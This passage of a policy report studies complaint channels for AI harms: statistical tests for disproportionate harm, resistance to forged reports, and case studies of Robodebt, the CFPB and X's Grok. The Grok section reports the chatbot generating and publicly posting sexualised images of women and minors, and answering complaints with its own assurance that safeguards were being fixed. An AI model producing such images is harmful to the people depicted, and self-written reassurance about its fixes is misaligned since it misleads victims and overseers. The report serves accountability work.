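The second experiment is closer to the case of complaints about AI, although its complaints were not real. US mortgage lenders must disclose data on their applicants, and journalists at The Markup had used the 2019 data to show that racial disparities in approvals remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints alone could have revealed such disparities.

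They used data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders, and divided people into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They then simulated three patterns of complaint:

- **Correlated:** refused applicants with healthier finances complained more. The chance of a complaint was 90% for those with a healthy ratio, 50% and 30% for the middle categories, and 10% for those with the worst ratio.
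- **All refusals:** everyone whom a lender refused complained.
- **Anti-correlated:** refused applicants with worse finances complained more. The chance was 10% for a healthy ratio and 90% for the worst.

The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the complaints. Relative risk is the true figure for the first group flagged, calculated from the full data. The last column shows how far the most report-prone group's report-to-harm ratio was above average, which is the smallest *b* that would be correct for every group.

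| Complaint pattern | Reports before alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk | Smallest correct *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 1.4 |
| All refusals | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 | 2.3 |
| Anti-correlated | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 | 2.7 |

With β = 1.8 and correlated complaints, one of the 100 runs had raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.

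The test found groups with a clearly higher risk under all three patterns, even when most complaints came from people with poor finances. Increasing β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the alarm at least 11 times slower but raised the average relative risk only modestly. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β. After an early alarm, the administrator can rerun the test on the same reports with a higher, stricter β without weakening the guarantee.

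These results are much better than the proof guarantees. With β = 1.2, the guaranteed relative risk is only 1.2/1.4, or 0.86, even under the most favourable pattern, which is no evidence of extra harm. With β = 1.8, the guarantee is 1.29 for correlated complaints and below 1 for the other two patterns. The flagged groups suffered more harm than average in this dataset, but an administrator who had only the complaints could not have been sure of that.

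In another test, with β = 1.6 and anti-correlated complaints, the faster counting method stopped after an average of 271 reports, compared with 1,688 for the betting test. But the groups it flagged had an average true relative risk of 1.05, so the first group flagged often suffered little or no extra harm.

Under this definition of harm, one group can also have a higher rate of harm than another even if a bank treats equally healthy applicants alike. Suppose it refuses 10% of applicants with healthy ratios, whatever their group. If 60% of one group and 30% of another have healthy ratios, the bank wrongly refuses 6% of the first group's applicants and 3% of the second's. An administrator could avoid this by letting *p* be each group's share of the applicants with healthy ratios and counting only complaints from those applicants. Even then, lenders consider more than debt and income, so a real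 disparity would justify demanding the bank's records before it justified accusing the bank of discrimination.

### Unknown population shares

The test works only if the administrator knows each group's share of the affected population. Drug regulators often lack this kind of figure. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, a study of the FDA's database of drug reports, notes that the database does not record how many people took each drug. Researchers therefore cannot use it to estimate how often a side effect occurs or how much a drug raises the risk.

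A wrong estimate of a group's share of users can cause a false alarm that more reports will not correct. Suppose an administrator believes that 10% of a chatbot's users belong to a group, but the true figure is 20%. If the group suffers average harm and reports at the average rate, it will file 20% of reports. With β = 1.5, the test treats any share of reports above 15% as suspicious, and it will flag the group after about 630 reports if its bets are well chosen. The test's guarantee against false alarms does not prevent this, because the group's share of reports is more than 1.5 times its assumed share of users.

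Shares are especially uncertain for groups defined by more than one trait. The government's vaccination data gave separate figures for age and sex, so Dai and colleagues multiplied them to estimate the share of, for example, males aged 12 to 17. This assumes the ratio of males to females is the same at every age. If 40% of a bank's applicants are women and 10% are under 25, multiplication gives 4% for women under 25. But if women make up three-quarters of applicants under 25, the true share is 7.5%. Shares can also change over time, as they did when vaccines became available to younger people, although the researchers say the test can be adapted to this.

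Reports may also be incomplete. In the aspirin and statin study, age was missing from 42% of reports and sex from 12%. When the researchers used only complete reports, they discarded nearly half the data, and only 21 of the 31 main signals still passed their tests. If members of one group are less willing to state their race on a complaint form, leaving out incomplete reports will hide some of the harm to that group.

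The company that runs an AI system is usually best placed to supply the shares. A developer knows what proportion of conversations used each model version or language, but may know nothing about its users' race. An outside body could pay for a survey, ask a regulator to demand the company's figures, or use public data, as the mortgage study did. It can allow for errors in its estimate by testing against the highest plausible share. In the chatbot example, an administrator who thought the share lay between 10% and 20% could use 20%. The administrator would raise an alarm only if the group filed more than 30% of reports.

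### Coordinated filing

The betting test assumes that people report real experiences. In the worked example, each report from the group adds 0.615 to the group's score, so ten fake reports in a row would raise the score from zero past the threshold. Someone who wanted to accuse a rival's lending software of discrimination could write ten fake reports in an afternoon.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, studied a similar problem in public rankings of AI models, where people can cast false votes to help a favourite. Older methods for handling bad data assume that an attacker corrupts at most a fixed fraction of the records at every step, and a sudden burst of forgeries breaks this assumption. Khosravi and Huo put no limit on the attacker and calculate how many forged records a finding could withstand. They do this by dividing the evidence beyond the threshold by the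 most that one forgery could add.

The same calculation works for complaints. If the administrator in the example keeps collecting reports after the alarm, the score will reach 12 after about 81 reports. That is 6.33 above the threshold, and 6.33/0.615 is about 10.3. The administrator could then publish the finding that the group is over-represented unless more than ten of the reports are fake. An attacker who could alter genuine reports, for example by changing the group a person named, would distort the score more with each report, so the finding would hold only if no more than eight were altered.

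Khosravi and Huo replayed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models' answers, and found that a few hundred rigged votes made standard methods support false rankings. Using their own method on the real votes, they found that the order of clearly separated models would withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when they tested all pairs of models at once, they could not confirm that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the evidence was too close.

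This number doesn't measure how many reports are fake, so the administrator still has to judge how large a campaign is plausible. A tolerance of ten gives little protection when a chatbot can write thousands of different complaints. A channel can confirm that reporters are separate people before counting them, or wait for a larger surplus of evidence before making a serious accusation.

Organised reporting by real victims causes a different problem. If a union asks its members to report unfair pay decisions, their complaints may all be true, but the members will report a larger share of their harms than other workers do. That increases *b* and weakens the conclusion about relative risk. Publicity can have the same effect. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news coverage, social media, legal cases and regulators' own actions among the influences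 on drug reports. An administrator who publishes an early alarm may therefore prompt more reports from the group it names. Reports that arrived before the announcement are better evidence than later ones.

Counting each person once also keeps the test from treating duplicate reports as independent evidence. For example, a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same patient's side effect.

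### Reports in people's own words

The vaccine test could start from a keyword, and the mortgage test from a list of refusals. But most people describe a problem with an AI system in their own words, so someone has to sort the descriptions into categories before a test can count them.

A fixed list of categories will miss new problems, but trends can't be measured if the categories change all the time. Dai and colleagues' monitor for posts on r/ChatGPT therefore runs two kinds of test. One checks how well the current categories describe new posts, and if the fit becomes too poor, software creates a new set from all the posts so far. The other checks whether a chosen category is growing. The monitor replaced its categories only three times in almost three years, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The last change removed a category about Google's chatbot Bard and added one about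 its successor, Gemini.

The growth test compares a category's level in new posts with its average in earlier ones. The new posts must arrive after someone has chosen the category, because a category that looks interesting in one batch of reports may be large there by chance. Using the same batch to find a pattern and to confirm it would make false alarms much more likely.

For the r/ChatGPT monitor, the choice of categories mattered more than their number. Testing more categories at once usually delayed an alarm by only a few weeks. The monitor would have raised an alarm later with a category that mixed medical and psychological advice than with one specifically about therapy.

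People also have to decide which categories deserve attention. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have triggered an alarm at about the same time as posts about therapy. In 2024 few people would have treated users' gratitude as a warning, although it may have been an early sign of attachment to the chatbot.

The trends probably do not come from a few prolific writers, since users posted an average of 1.5 times and only 32 of more than 89,000 posted over 50 times. But Reddit's users are more likely to be young, male, white and educated than the general population, and they do not reliably state in their posts which groups they belong to, so an administrator could not use the posts to test whether ChatGPT harms one group more than another. A form with space for a free description and a few optional questions about the person, the product and its version would let an administrator both find trends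 and compare harm between groups.

Sorting errors can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice most often in Swahili, and the sorting software recognises 90% of English complaints about this advice but only 45% of Swahili ones. Swahili speakers' apparent share of these complaints would fall by up to half, possibly below the level that triggers an alarm. An administrator can check for this by having fluent readers sort a random sample of reports in each language and comparing their results with the software's.

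## From a received report to a correction

Suppose a woman tells a regulator on 10 June that a chatbot advised her father on 3 March to double the dose of his heart medicine, and she attaches a screenshot. An official who believes her still has to find out what the chatbot wrote, which version of the model wrote it and whether it gives other people the same advice.

| Step | What the recipient needs | Who often lacks it |
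|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Staff, and a way to ask questions | Companies that send only automatic replies |
| Triage | Expertise and a rule for urgent cases | General complaint offices |
| Preserve evidence | Power to stop deletion | Nonprofits, business customers |
| Reproduce the behaviour | The same model version and settings | Almost everyone except the developer |
| Obtain logs | Control of the servers, or a legal power to demand records | Researchers, reporters |
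| Decide | Authority to rule on the dispute | Bodies that only pass complaints on |
| Order or make a change | Control of the system, or binding powers | Nonprofits, most ombudsmen |
| Check the change | Testers and continued access | Regulators without technical staff |
| Tell the reporter | Contact details and freedom to disclose | Regulators bound by secrecy during a case |

The official's first reply should confirm receipt, ask for the father's account details, and ask the family not to delete the conversation. The official should also warn the developer immediately, before deciding whether anyone broke a rule, because the same advice could hurt someone else this week.

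### Recovering what the system did

By June, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the answers in March. Keeping a copy of the old model is not enough to reproduce those answers, because they also depended on the system prompt, safety filters and other settings in use that day. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour overnight in April 2025 by editing only the system prompt. Testing the current version can show whether the danger continues, but not what happened in March.

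The conversation may also have been deleted. If the developer deletes chats after 90 days, it would have erased this one on 1 June, nine days before the complaint. A recipient that can stop deletion should therefore do so before finishing triage.

Such orders reduce users' privacy. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had chosen to erase. The duty to keep new output ended that September. An order about a single medical complaint could be limited to the account, the model version and a range of dates.

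Even with the right model, asking the father's last question from a new account may not produce the same answer, because the advice may have depended on weeks of earlier messages or on details the chatbot had stored about him. An investigator would have to replay the whole conversation many times, and usually only the developer can do this under the original conditions.

Companies can also refuse outsiders access by claiming trade secrecy. In its February 2025 ruling on the automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A nonprofit has no such procedure. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into sexualised images.

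A repair needs its own test, with a target set in advance. If a chatbot gave dangerous dosing advice in 3% of trials before a change and 0.75% afterwards, the developer could truthfully report a 75% improvement, but a million similar questions would still produce about 7,500 dangerous answers. Outsiders may not learn whether a company has changed anything. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study of regretted videos but, as Dai and colleagues point out, never disclosed whether the study had led it to change its algorithm.

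### Consumer complaints about financial companies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards huge numbers of complaints to companies, which generally have 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in complicated cases. The Bureau does not normally rule on who is right. A bank can therefore correct one customer's record and leave the software that caused the error unchanged.

The Bureau gives a more favourable account than Dai and colleagues, who know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints in aggregate. In October 2017 it reported that complaints had prompted actions that brought more than $750 million in relief to student loan borrowers. In January 2022 its analysis of complaints found that the three largest credit reporting companies had reported relief in under 2% of covered complaints in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. Three years later it sued one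 of the companies, Experian, over what it called sham investigations of disputed errors. Experian rejected the accusation.

Dai and colleagues' statement is therefore probably too strong, at least for student loans. But the Bureau also examines financial companies directly, and its public record rarely shows whether a pattern in the complaints started a case or supported one already under way. The Bureau could settle this by stating in each enforcement action how the case began. The data can be used to find such patterns, since academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together.

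That analysis is becoming harder for outsiders. On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing its charts of the data and the *narratives*, the descriptions that consumers write in their own words. The law requires it to keep the database, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). About 3.84 million of the 17.2 million complaints had a published narrative, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*. The Bureau will still collect complaints, track companies' responses and share data with other agencies.

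In its announcement, the CFPB (2026) argued that the narratives were unverified, gave only one side and often caused confusion. The American Financial Services Association, which represents lenders, had long made the same case. "A complaint is a claim, not a finding," it wrote in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026). In *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, the National Consumer Law Center responds that the public is losing information it could use to hold companies accountable.

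A consumer's narrative proves little by itself, as the lenders say. But journalists and researchers will no longer see new narratives, and the remaining fields use fixed categories, which could hide a new problem such as a lender's chatbot inventing repayment rules. The Bureau's staff can still read the narratives.

According to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, the Bureau now also makes people attest, before they open the form, that their information is true and that they have already gone to the credit reporting company, as its rules require.

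### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning, drew many complaints, and several of the bodies that received them could see what was wrong. Its central fault lay in simple arithmetic that anyone with a calculator could reproduce.

Welfare recipients had to declare their income every two weeks. The scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. A student might have earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. The government expected recipients to prove that they did not owe such debts, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

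A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It described Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal" and traced a series of warnings:

- **2014:** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers in cabinet left this out.
- **Early 2017:** Complaints and press coverage surged. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the scheme was raising false debts.
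- **March 2017:** Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt.
- **April 2017:** The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's letters and usability, but did not rule on whether it was lawful.
- **August 2018:** An outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department left it in draft.

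The tribunal could cancel the debt in each case but could not stop the scheme. Its first-level decisions were unpublished and did not bind officials in other cases. When the government lost, it did not appeal, which avoided a public ruling at the next level. It continued to use the method on everyone else.

The Ombudsman could investigate and make recommendations but could not give orders. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report in defence of the scheme, so the complaint process helped protect it.

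Taylor's warning reached the top of the department that ran Robodebt, but managers there were committed to the scheme and its promised savings. She needed a recipient outside the department with the power to obtain the 2014 legal advice and suspend the debts. An anonymous channel would not have helped, because the department already had the information and chose not to act on it.

The correction came only after two women sued in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled the first woman's debt, which removed the need for a ruling. In the second case, the government conceded in November that the debt had no legal basis. By then it had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a later settlement.

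The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for agency heads to help the Ombudsman, and a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions. The second measure would make it harder for an agency to fix cases one at a time, because if it repeatedly lost for the same reason, somebody would have to decide whether that reason applied to everyone.

### Grok's sexualised images

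In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. By 3 January, users were complaining that it had made sexualised pictures of women and children (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Grok's account replied, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot writes that account's posts, so the reply was poor evidence that any employee had read the complaints.

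Outsiders could measure the problem because the images were public. On 5 January, the nonprofit AI Forensics published an analysis of more than 20,000 images. It reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and that an AI model judged 2% to show people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

Two larger estimates followed. The New York Times (*Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, 2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of its posts. The newspaper used two AI models to sort 525,000 images from the first week of January, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and found that 65% were sexualised, which implies about three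 million.

The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. None of the counts is a count of victims, because one person could appear in many images and some adults may have agreed to theirs.

Regulators moved quickly at first:

- **5 January:** Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asked X to explain how the images had spread.
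- **8 January:** The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It had not yet opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*.
- **9 and 14 January:** X restricted the image feature.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation and sent binding demands for information the following week.
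- **26 January:** The Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, described in European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

X restricted the feature within about two weeks of the first widespread complaints, but Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after complaints surged in early 2017. One reason for the difference is that anyone could see and count Grok's images, while each person who received a Robodebt letter could see only their own. X also faced regulators in several countries that could fine it, whereas the bodies reviewing Robodebt could not impose a penalty.

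Restricting the feature left some of the images Grok had already made online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the child images in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on 15 January. The separate Grok app could reportedly still undress people in photographs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a new investigation in June found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's platform.

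In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act generally covers images a chatbot creates without searching the internet only if the images are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI, Grok's developer.

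Ofcom also tested X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. X had changed the feature in January, so the tests could show how well the new restrictions worked but not how the earlier version had behaved. Investigators need the company's records to find that out, which is why the Commission's early order to keep them is so useful.

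Those records matter because X is supposed to assess serious risks in advance. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The law relies on platforms to decide which of their services to assess, but Vergnolle argues that they should not be able to leave out a built-in chatbot.

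The formal cases are much slower than the first response. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It had discovered that some accounts could view pornography on X without proving their age, and X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set that part of the case aside without making any finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X will face no penalty for the earlier failure unless Ofcom returns to it. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

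The Commission's case was also undecided in early December. Its order to keep records expires at the end of the month unless officials extend it. Such cases can take years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December, more than two and a half years after the proceedings against Meta began. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028.

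Individual victims have had to seek help elsewhere. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that police can pursue the users who requested the images, but that anonymous accounts, foreign companies and limited access to platform data hinder their investigations.

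### Who should run the channel

The best argument for reporting to the company is that it can act the same night without a legal demand. When a chatbot is recommending dangerous doses, an outside channel would only add a step.

A regulator can compel a reluctant company to answer. Ofcom's information demands were binding, and the European Commission secured X's records before it opened a case. But a regulator can act only within its remit, so Ofcom could investigate images on X but not those made in the Grok app.

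An independent body is most useful when neither the company nor the government wants to hear the complaint. The government ran Robodebt, so a regulator that answered to the same ministers would have had a similar conflict of interest. People who would not trust the company or the government with their names may also be willing to report to an independent body. But without a right to records, that body may end up like the Ombudsman, with officials deciding what it sees.

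An independent body could receive reports and send urgent ones to the developer the same day, with a copy to the regulator. The developer would make repairs, and the regulator would step in if the developer missed a deadline or disputed a serious report. Insiders should be able to tell the body not to contact the company, since even an anonymised report may reveal its source. Splitting the work among organisations costs money and creates more places where a report can get lost, so one of them should remain responsible for telling the person who made the report what happened.

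Independence also depends on the people who decide cases. Carney's term on the tribunal ended in 2017, a few months after his rulings, and the government did not renew it. This does not prove that the rulings were the reason, but a fixed term that the government cannot renew would remove that suspicion. A protected budget and the right to publish without a minister's approval would also help.

### What to publish and when

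Publishing reports lets other victims recognise their own experience and lets outsiders check whether a regulator is ignoring a pattern. It can also expose the people involved, since a description of an error in a named hospital's software may identify the one nurse who was on duty. Republishing a sexualised image would harm its subject again. Details of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers.

A channel can publish monthly totals by product and type of problem before it publishes written descriptions. The totals reveal little about individuals if the channel withholds very small numbers. The descriptions can follow once staff have removed identifying details and, for flaws that attackers could exploit, once the flaw has been repaired. The CFPB published narratives only with the consumer's consent and after removing personal information. It could have answered the criticism that the narratives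 were one-sided by printing the company's reply beside each of them.

Regulators also have to be careful about what they say during a live case. Ofcom declined to give a running commentary on its investigation of X because it must treat the company fairly and wants its final decision to survive a challenge. It could still tell complainants which stage a case has reached and when to expect an update, without revealing the evidence.

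### Measuring whether a channel works

A channel that reports only how many complaints it received reveals almost nothing about its performance. Six other measures would be more informative.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Who publishes something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | Automatic replies count as fast | The CFPB shows whether companies responded on time |
| Share of reports verified | Strict staff reject true reports | curl's lead developer has given figures for security reports |
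| Share leading to a change | Trivial changes count as much as major ones | Online platforms report action on notices under the Digital Services Act |
| Time from report to repair | Unrepaired cases drop out | Platforms report their median time to act on notices |
| Share of repairs that fail a later test | Easy tests produce good results | No major AI channel appears to |
| Retaliation rate | People who suffered may not answer | No major AI channel appears to |

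The platforms' figures show how quickly they deal with notices of illegal content, but not whether they fixed the system that produced it. The AI Office has announced deadlines for replying to insiders but does not seem to have published how often it meets them.

Some posts can wait days for review even when a platform meets its targets. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected illegal hate and terror posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. If X reviewed 85 of every 100 posts in five hours and the other 15 in 130 hours, the average would be just under 24 hours and X would keep both promises, even though 15 posts had waited more than five days. A channel should therefore also publish the wait for its slowest cases.

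A company can also handle reports quickly but poorly. X's first quarterly report to Ofcom showed faster reviews, but the regulator still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. An outside reviewer could recheck a random sample of closed reports, including rejected ones, and publish how often they disagreed with the first decision.

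Retaliation is the hardest to measure, because it may happen months after a channel closes the case. The channel could contact insiders after six and twelve months through the anonymous inbox they used to report. If 25 of 40 people replied and five described retaliation, the rate among those who replied would be 20%. The rate among all 40 could be from 12.5% to 50%, depending on how many of the other 15 faced retaliation. The channel should publish that range and the response rate, since people who have lost their jobs may have stopped checking the inbox.
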